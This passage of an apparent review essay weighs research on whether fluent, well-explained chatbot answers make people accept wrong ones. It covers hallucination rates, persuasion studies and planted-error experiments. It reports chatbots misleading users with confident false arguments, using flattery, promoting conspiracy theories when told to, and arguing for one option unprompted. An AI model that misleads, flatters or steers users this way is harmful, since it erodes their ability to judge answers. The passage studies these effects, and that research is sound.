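If a check takes ten minutes and all the answers look alike, her best policy is to check none of them. This is reasonable, but it still leaves her nearly eight hours worse off than if she could tell which questions were hard. A human adviser might have shown her which ones were hard by hesitating or saying he would have to ask a colleague. If a chatbot answers everything in the same assured prose, she has to guess from other clues, such as how obscure the subject is.

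Fluency could therefore do harm without making anyone more credulous. In this example, the woman's overall trust in the chatbot is exactly right, and uniform prose harms her only by hiding where a few minutes of checking would do the most good. Critics usually suppose a different harm, that smooth writing persuades people to believe answers they would otherwise have doubted.

### How often chatbots guess

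A chatbot could point out the hard questions itself by admitting when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines or answers only partially.

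Leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's other figures imply a rate above 50% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right.

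Over the whole test, Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong only about 12% of the time. The hallucination rate is higher because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. A reader who took that rate for the chance that an answer is wrong would wrongly conclude that every answer needs checking.

Even 12% is probably too high for everyday questions. The test is deliberately hard, and the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. It also measures the knowledge stored in the model, whereas many chatbots can search the web before they answer. Old impressions of chatbots don't help users much in estimating *p* either, because the models change so fast. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

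A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines most of the questions that are difficult for it. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8%. A chatbot that keeps declining to answer is not much help to a busy person.

Two equally knowledgeable chatbots, however, can need very different amounts of checking, depending on how often they guess. Suppose each can answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20 and declines the rest, so 12 of its 92 answers are wrong, an error rate of 13%. With ten-minute checks and the same stakes as before, the woman would gain almost nothing by checking them all. The second guesses wrongly on only 5% of the other 20 and declines the rest, so one of its 81 answers is wrong. She can accept all 81 unchecked and spend her time on the 19 questions it declined.

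## Whether smooth and well-explained text is believed more

Suppose the chatbot had two versions of its answer to the woman with the boiler. Both estimate savings of £600 a year and give the same reasons at the same length, but one is well organised and the other has long, tangled sentences. If she believes the well-organised version more readily, fluency explains the difference, since nothing else has changed. Experiments on chatbots seldom isolate fluency this way. Researchers usually compare a bare answer with an explained one, or a short explanation with a long one, which changes what the reader learns as well as how easily she reads it. The tests that best isolate fluency are older and use single sentences.

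### The same sentence, made easier to read

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether they were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students called the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so the ease of reading seems to have made the difference.

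Reber and Schwarz tested 229 students on 32 statements and found a small difference between how true the clear and faint statements seemed. The effect size *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was about 0.13. With an effect of that size, a clear statement picked at random would seem truer than a faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if clarity made no difference.

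Even this small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two new experiments for *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, showing people statements in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which confirms that they were easier to process, but did not judge them any truer. When the researchers pooled their results with earlier ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

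Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and 0.50 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tend to overestimate effects, partly because journals prefer striking results, and after correcting for this Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37. At that size, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

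However, repetition doesn't test fluency alone, because a repeated sentence is familiar as well as easier to take in. A reader may also reasonably suppose that a claim she keeps seeing has some basis. If the woman sees the £600 figure in three separate conversations, it may seem truer by the third, even if the chatbot words it clumsily.

Experimenters can also change the wording, which is closest to how chatbot answers differ from one another, but it is hard to do this without changing anything else. "The pump halved the Patels' bill" is easier to picture than "heat pumps reduce household expenditure", but it also sounds as if the writer knows the family.

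If ease makes people stop thinking, difficulty should make them think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people did better on reasoning problems, including Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, when the type was hard to read. This would have been good evidence for Shaw and Nave's proposal that fluent answers weaken the feelings that trigger slow thinking. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled a series of replications and found no support for the benefit. Nguyen's argument loses what would have been its most direct experimental support, but it isn't refuted, because he regards ease as only the simplest part of clarity, and hard-to-read type doesn't change an argument's structure.

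### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of a chatbot's explanations separately from the certainty they expressed. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. Some participants read only that the model was sure the answer was velocity, while others read a one-sentence reason or a paragraph of physics. The answers without a reason were typically nine words long, the short explanations 24 to 34 words, and the long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

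People had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and still more in answers with long explanations. The evidence for the difference between long and short explanations was strong, since the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, participants would have put more confidence in the right answer 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% of the time after bare answers, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

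Participants responded to stated doubt as well as to polish. They were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", whichever model had produced it.

Chatbots usually left that doubt out, which is relevant to the worry that all answers look alike. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they could tell right answers from wrong ones only about 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers separated the two 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information that could have helped readers decide which answers to check. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and they got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers deliberately included many hard ones. We therefore can't assume the same amount of overconfidence with the chatbots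 of 2026. People's tendency to trust longer explanations depends more on the reader and may well have lasted.

### Explanations of wrong answers

An explanation might expose a mistake as well as disguise it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and an imaginary chatbot called Theta. The study used factual questions that most people in a pilot study had answered wrongly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation and linked to sources.

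| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the questions had tempting wrong answers. Explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 5 when it was wrong. On these figures, if a chatbot got nine out of ten such questions right, its users would answer 63% correctly without explanations and 72% with them, despite accepting slightly more of its errors. Explanations would lower users' overall accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong about 70% of the time or more.

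Sources helped participants more in telling right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. Agreement with wrong answers fell to 68% when people saw sources alone, but adding an explanation brought it back to 77%, undoing most of the benefit.

Kim and colleagues also asked people whether they would ask Theta a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65% said they would if it came without an explanation, but only 28% if it came with one. Among experiments on chatbot explanations, this result comes closest to Nguyen's claim that people take a sense of clarity as a signal to stop inquiring. It is not decisive, because the explanation may have already answered what some people would have asked.

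Contradictions in an explanation seem to have made readers less likely to accept a wrong answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the consistent ones 83% of the time, so most people who met a contradiction still accepted the answer. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

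### Showing the reasoning

Many chatbots now display the steps leading to an answer, in full or in summary, and companies promote these "reasoning traces" as a form of transparency. For *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in American law school admissions tests. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group saw only its answers, another also saw a short summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button for the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the models got exactly five of the ten right.

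| Average | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between answers alone and answers with summaries is fairer, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point and made no detectable difference to how many problems people solved. People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems, but they used a different, wordier model, gpt-oss-20b. Although the two models had scored the same on the chosen problems, their reasoning may have differed in quality. The button also changed how people worked.

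All three groups greatly overestimated their scores. Explanations can't be the main reason, since people who saw only answers still overestimated by 1.7 problems out of ten. Most participants weren't simply copying either, since copying every answer would have earned a score of five, and each group averaged more.

Fernandes and colleagues suspect that fluency caused the inflated estimates. People who saw reasoning found the chatbot more appealing, and those who found it more appealing overestimated themselves more. But the researchers measured appeal by asking about interest, excitement and novelty, which are not the same as ease. On questions closer to ease of use, people who saw summaries rated the chatbot no higher than people who saw bare answers. Those who saw the full reasoning rated it higher on one of two such measures, though about a tenth of them complained that the reasoning was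 a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

### The "fluency trap"

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about prose style in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They argue that readers still treat good writing as a sign of competence, although AI now produces it for almost nothing, and they call this the fluency trap. To test this, they asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false summaries were as polished as the true ones. One credited silk production to an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed. When the summaries carried no label, the false ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance.

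This result is weaker than it looks. Each person rated only one unlabelled text, so the comparison rests on 81 ratings. The reported statistics are consistent with an average rating for the true text anywhere from 1.7 points below that of the false texts to 0.7 points above it. Different people also read the true and false texts. The unlabelled false texts were about silk and matcha, while the true one was about quantum computing, which readers may well have found harder to believe. Most importantly, nobody read a clumsy version, so the experiment could not show that fluency made people believe the false texts.

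People are often better at telling true from false than the 81 ratings suggest. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering more than 194,000 participants and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12, a large effect). News is easier to judge, since readers usually know something about the events and some false stories are absurd. Even a careful reader of the silk and matcha texts would have had to guess, because the researchers had excluded experts and made sure that the style gave no clue to accuracy.

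Zhang and colleagues also showed that people will doubt fluent text when they have a better clue to whether it is true. Each participant also rated one text beside a panel that counted how many of its claims were supported by sources, and one with a plain "Made with AI" banner. With the panel, true texts averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93. With the banner, the averages were 6.70 and 5.04. But the panel made the answer almost obvious, because the researchers set it by hand to be right every time. The false texts shown with it were also all about matcha. When the researchers separately tested an automatic version on 200 chatbot answers, it was barely better than chance at identifying the false ones.

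Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a similar term, "fluency illusion", in *Between Knowledge and Care*, a study of chatbot advice on type 2 diabetes. They use it to describe polished answers that sound more authoritative than their medical content warrants. They drew the idea from the accounts of 21 patients and the judgements of seven specialists. This evidence is reason to take the problem seriously in medicine, but the researchers did not vary the wording, so they could not measure how much the polish mattered.

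### Whether chatbot prose is easy to read

Chatbot text is sometimes hard to read by the usual formulas, although the whole argument assumes that it is easy to take in. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) compared 1,498 professional fact-checks of false claims about COVID-19 with versions written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models' articles scored as harder to read on two readability formulas, which estimate the level of schooling a reader needs from features such as word and sentence length.

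Readers' judgments differed from the formulas' scores. The researchers gave 99 people pairs of articles of similar length, one by a professional and one by a model, without mentioning AI. People found the model's article clearer in 62% of the comparisons and more persuasive in about the same share. They liked that it began with the main point, left out side issues and kept a calm tone. Some of the professional articles struck them as scattered or angry. A formula that counts syllables doesn't measure whether the main point comes first. The formulas were still partly right, because readers were more likely to prefer a model's article for clarity when its sentences and words were simpler.

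Confidence does not explain the preference either, because the models' articles expressed slightly less certainty than the professionals' did, by an automated measure. Readers praised the models' articles for citing reputable organisations, though Zhou and colleagues warn that such citations can be wrong or invented. Readers could have been responding to the articles' structure, neutral tone or apparent expertise, and we can't tell which from this comparison. The models were old by 2026, so the readability scores may not apply to current chatbots.

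### Separating ease from explanation

These studies are often cited together as evidence about fluency, but most of them changed something else at the same time.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz; Aktepe and Heck | Colour of the print | Little or nothing |
| Studies pooled by Ye and colleagues | Whether people had met the statement before | Familiarity |
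| Steyvers and colleagues | Length of the explanation | Number of reasons given |
| Kim and colleagues | Presence of an explanation | Length, detail and reasons |
| Fernandes and colleagues, summaries | Presence of a summary | Length, detail and extra questions after each problem |
| Fernandes and colleagues, full reasoning | Presence of the full reasoning | The model, and a button that hid the answer |
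| Zhang and colleagues, unlabelled texts | Truth of the text | Topic and readers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Human or AI writer | Structure, tone and evidence |

Only the colour experiments come close to isolating ease of reading, and they found a very small effect or none. The chatbot experiments found clearer effects, but ease does not explain them well. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had the least confidence in the bare answers, even though a sentence of nine words takes less effort to read than a paragraph of 115. More likely, people take a detailed account as a sign that its writer knows the subject. As with fluency, how fair that inference is depends on how often the chatbot's explained answers are right.

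The claim that people believe such text more therefore holds much better for well-explained text than for fluent text. Companies could make a chatbot write less smoothly and lose little of substance. But if explanations are what persuade people, removing them would also take away the reasons a careful reader needs to find a mistake, such as the two population figures that revealed the error about Brazil.

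Nguyen's supposition lacks direct support, but it would now be easy to test by varying the clarity of answers while keeping their content fixed. A language model could write clear and muddled versions of both correct and incorrect answers, and participants could open a source before deciding whether to accept each one. If they believed the clear versions more, whether or not the answers were correct, and opened fewer sources after reading them, this would directly support his supposition.

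## What makes a chatbot's arguments persuasive

People believe an answer more readily when it is well explained, but an explanation combines facts, an air of expertise, and more material than most readers will check. Persuasion researchers have tried to separate the effects of these by having chatbots argue for a position and measuring how far people move towards it. They have also had chatbots argue for false positions to test whether creating a false belief is as easy as correcting one.

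### Counting the claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

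The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, more than with any other approach. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving a model personal information about the reader added less than half a point.

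Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation and found that approaches with more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 of a point per claim. But the claims may not have caused the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned only the approaches. An instruction to use evidence may also lead a model to choose better arguments or sound more expert. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion, 0.76, is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.99.

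Some of the models became less accurate when they concentrated on facts. Overall, 81% of the claims passed an automated fact-check, which agreed well with human fact-checkers on a sample. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims passed when it concentrated on facts, compared with 78% when it used other approaches. This may be because a model that has to produce more facts has fewer accurate ones left to use. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, though this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

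### More claims than anyone can check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the chatbots still moved people 4.6 points further. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

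A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation makes one every 23 seconds. If each took two minutes to look up, checking them all would take about an hour and a quarter. Suppose the claims all favour heat pumps and the woman with the boiler spots three weak ones. She may think that a position with 34 remaining arguments behind it is probably right. That would be a fair inference if a heating engineer had made the claims, because an engineer would struggle to invent 34 reasons on the spot, but a chatbot can produce as many for either side. If she followed Simon's rule against signing in front of a salesman, she would have until the next day to look up some of the claims.

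Neither study tests this explanation. The researchers did not vary how much time people had to check claims or whether they could look things up, and limiting the chatbots changed the length and speed of their messages as well as the number of claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular reader, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two reasons could apply even to someone who checked every claim, provided the claims were true.

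Other results from the study are mixed. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), so they were evidently not screening out the false ones. But opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the chatbots' effects did not fade faster than the humans'. Five to ten months later, 1.9 of the chatbots' original 12.9 points remained, compared with 0.4 of the human persuaders' 7.3. This is weak evidence because so little of either effect remained.

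### Sounding certain

Chatbots might also persuade because they sound surer than people do. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others exchanged messages with an adviser, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human advisers earned it for successful persuasion.

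| Adviser | Score when the adviser argued for the right answer | Score when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

People who worked alone scored 70%, so Claude both raised and lowered scores more than the human advisers did. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 outdid the human advisers only when misleading people.

Ease of reading probably doesn't explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question to the humans' 14, and a standard readability formula rated its messages at the reading level of an American 13-year-old, several years above the humans' messages. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and that people complied more with advisers who used such words. They estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of Claude's lead. But they did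 not vary the wording, so people may have been persuaded by something else that accompanies these words. In the contest with the debaters, the chatbots used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won.

Claude's advantage over human advisers shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people gave the answer their adviser wanted about 13 percentage points more often with Claude than with a human. The gap narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave four points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer after Claude argued for a wrong one, their compliance on later questions fell from 73% to 61%. There was no such drop with human advisers. People can apparently become warier of a chatbot within one sitting, at least when they know enough to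 recognize that it is wrong.

### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Chatbots can use the same persuasive power to correct people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news briefing on the study. The result suggests that many believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons, whereas influential theories had held that people cling to conspiracy beliefs because those beliefs meet psychological needs.

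Later experiments make it unlikely that people were just deferring to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method works even when people think the chatbot is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0, concluded that the chatbot succeeded despite being recognisable as an AI. The source still matters somewhat, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it is politically biased.

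Persuasion also seems to depend on how a chatbot presents the facts, not just on how many it gives. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested chatbot conversations on new theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more than after an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points more than after reading a fixed list of information. A conversation may work better than a list because it can answer a person's particular objections, or because it holds attention for longer.

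These chatbots argued only against conspiracy theories, so their success doesn't show that evidence persuades people more readily of true claims than of false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard version did about as well in both directions. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger. But arguments against a theory produced large changes in belief more often, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

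Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but almost as effective as before at debunking them. In some conversations it ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend, while in others it still raised belief by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Of the four newer models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side. In these experiments, then, the advantage of truth over falsehood came mostly from limits on the chatbot and little from readers' judgement. However, after the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

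### Advisers with a track record

People use the same chatbot repeatedly, so they might learn how much to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's answer.

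The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, instructed to defend an assigned answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, they adopted the chatbot's answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Its record influenced them, but most still followed it after it had been wrong four times in a row. In the second experiment, another 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the right answers. The chatbot's record made no difference, and the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

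The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot always had to argue for a wrong answer. Some students talked with the chatbot, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave its answer without a reason. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

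| Form of advice | Chatbot right on all four earlier questions | Chatbot wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students who had conversations followed the chatbot with the bad record slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, conversations succeeded 42% of the time and hints 17%, so the students were responding to more than just the fact that an AI had given an answer.

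Feedback protected students from the bad chatbot but seems to have made them more likely to be misled by a single error from the good one. That error misled 67% of students who received feedback and 38% of those who didn't. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high, falls when people see errors, and rises little when they see successes. Most of their comparisons fit this, but the higher rate among students who received feedback suggests that confirmed successes can also add to trust.

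The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and both had to defend assigned answers. The participants were adults recruited online, who received feedback throughout. Over all five discussions, they ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65%. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, participants followed the chatbot 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show that a good record helped them.

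Being right may have helped the humans less because they explained right answers badly. When they defended a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a partner that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was associated with successful persuasion, even when they considered only the chatbot's first message and controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as experienced in the subject were not.

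### When truth has an advantage

Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the right answer made a chatbot more persuasive only with people who already felt confident. People who were 50% sure of an answer were about as easy to move to a wrong answer as to a right one. With people who were 90% sure, the chatbot succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the right answer. The difference came mainly from confident people who were right holding out more often, while those who were wrong usually gave way.

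The advantage appeared in conversations but not with hints, perhaps because a false answer is hard to defend at length. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations.

Confidence is unreliable protection, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. The woman with the boiler had no opinion on heat pumps, so on this evidence a false case would have persuaded her about as easily as a true one. The same may be true of the people Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited because they were unsure.

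In the quiz with paid advisers, Claude lowered scores by 15 points when it misled people and raised them by 12 when it helped. But people who worked alone already got 70% right, so scores had less room to rise than to fall. Claude's help removed about two-fifths of the errors people would have made alone, while its deception spoiled about a fifth of their right answers. By that measure truth had the advantage, as one would expect if people knew something about the questions.

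Differences in knowledge may also explain why those quiz takers grew warier of Claude, while the students without feedback did not grow warier of GPT-4.5. The students scored 49% unaided, about what they would get by guessing. They resisted false claims more than true ones in the early discussions, but by the last question they followed the chatbot just as readily. It seems they could doubt an answer without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

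### Chatbots with an assigned position

In all of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. A chatbot told to defend a wrong answer will give reasons for it and reply to objections, whereas one that has merely made a mistake may correct it when the user asks a question. The experiments also made chatbots wrong far more often than they are in ordinary use. The 48% in the third experiment is the success rate of a deliberate attempt to mislead, so it is weak evidence of how often people accept wrong answers to ordinary questions. The students also had no financial reason to be careful, but Claude still misled many of the quiz takers, who did have one.

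Chatbots also argue in this style outside experiments. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined chatbots' replies to people seeking everyday advice. The chatbots used persuasive strategies in virtually every conversation, mainly appeals to logic and to numbers, though nobody had told them to persuade. People answering on the same topics on Reddit relied more on negative emotion and the experiences of non-experts. A user who asks a chatbot for advice may therefore get a case for one option, with figures, without having asked for one.

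## How often people accept wrong answers

Chatbots usually give wrong answers by mistake, not because they were instructed to mislead. To measure how often people accept such mistakes, researchers plant errors in a chatbot's answers and leave people free to ignore them. Acceptance rates are high, but they don't directly measure harm, because some people would have made the same mistake alone and others had good reason to expect a right answer.

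### Planted errors in a reasoning test

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven problems like the one about the widgets. About a third worked alone. The other 238 could use a chatbot, GPT-4o, shown beside each problem, as much as they liked or not at all. For each problem, the researchers' software randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

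| | Worked alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it about four times in five. They rejected wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones, so they were not copying blindly. But these problems take only a little arithmetic to check.

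People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and those who did well on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. High scorers could probably solve more of the problems themselves, which would have made the errors easier to see. Shaw and Nave did not assign trust or ability at random, so these differences don't show that lowering someone's trust would protect them.

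### What the wrong answers cost

When people opened the chat on problems where it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. They opened it on 52.8% of these problems, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such problems (79.8% × 52.8%). Yet their accuracy on these problems was only 14.3 percentage points lower than that of people who worked alone (31.5% versus 45.8%).

The gap between 42 and 14 arises because the planted error was the answer that many people would have reached anyway. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 100 problems and people follow it on 42. If the advice made no difference on the other 58, people would have answered about 14 of those 42 correctly without it and got the other 28 wrong anyway. The advice could have spoiled more than 14 answers, since a faulty explanation may also have prompted a few people to think harder and find the right answer, which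 would offset some of the spoiled ones.

Right advice did more good than wrong advice did harm. It raised accuracy by 25.2 points, so a chatbot that was right only half the time still lifted the average score from 45.8% to about 51%. How bad would it have to be before people did better without it? If *r* is the share of problems it gets right, people with the chatbot do as well as people alone when

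71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) = 45.8

which gives *r* = 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. The score of the people who worked alone has a margin of error, and allowing for that alone puts the break-even point anywhere from about 28% to 45%.

This result depends on people behaving the same way however accurate the chatbot is. That is plausible for seven problems with no feedback, but less so for months of use, when people might notice that a chatbot is usually wrong and stop asking it. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious and ignores any effect on people's confidence or later ability.

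It also assumes that the chatbot makes the same mistakes as its users, but a real chatbot's errors may be unrelated to theirs. Suppose people followed such errors just as often, and that those who did would otherwise have been right 45.8% of the time, like the people who worked alone. Wrong advice would then turn about 19 answers in 100 from right to wrong, instead of 14, and the break-even point would rise to 43%. But people might reject more of these errors, because a wrong answer that matches no one's intuition is easier to doubt.

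Leading chatbots are far more accurate than 36% on most questions, and with a highly accurate chatbot, most errors would come from people not using its correct answers. If the chatbot were right on 95 problems out of 100 and people used it exactly as they did in the experiment, they would get about 69 right. Only three or four of their 31 errors would come from problems where the chatbot was wrong. The rest would come from problems where it was right but they either didn't ask it or didn't follow its answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check chatbot answers, calls such underreliance understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. However, people in a laboratory may simply have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, in which case they lost nothing by declining help.

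### Surer than they should be

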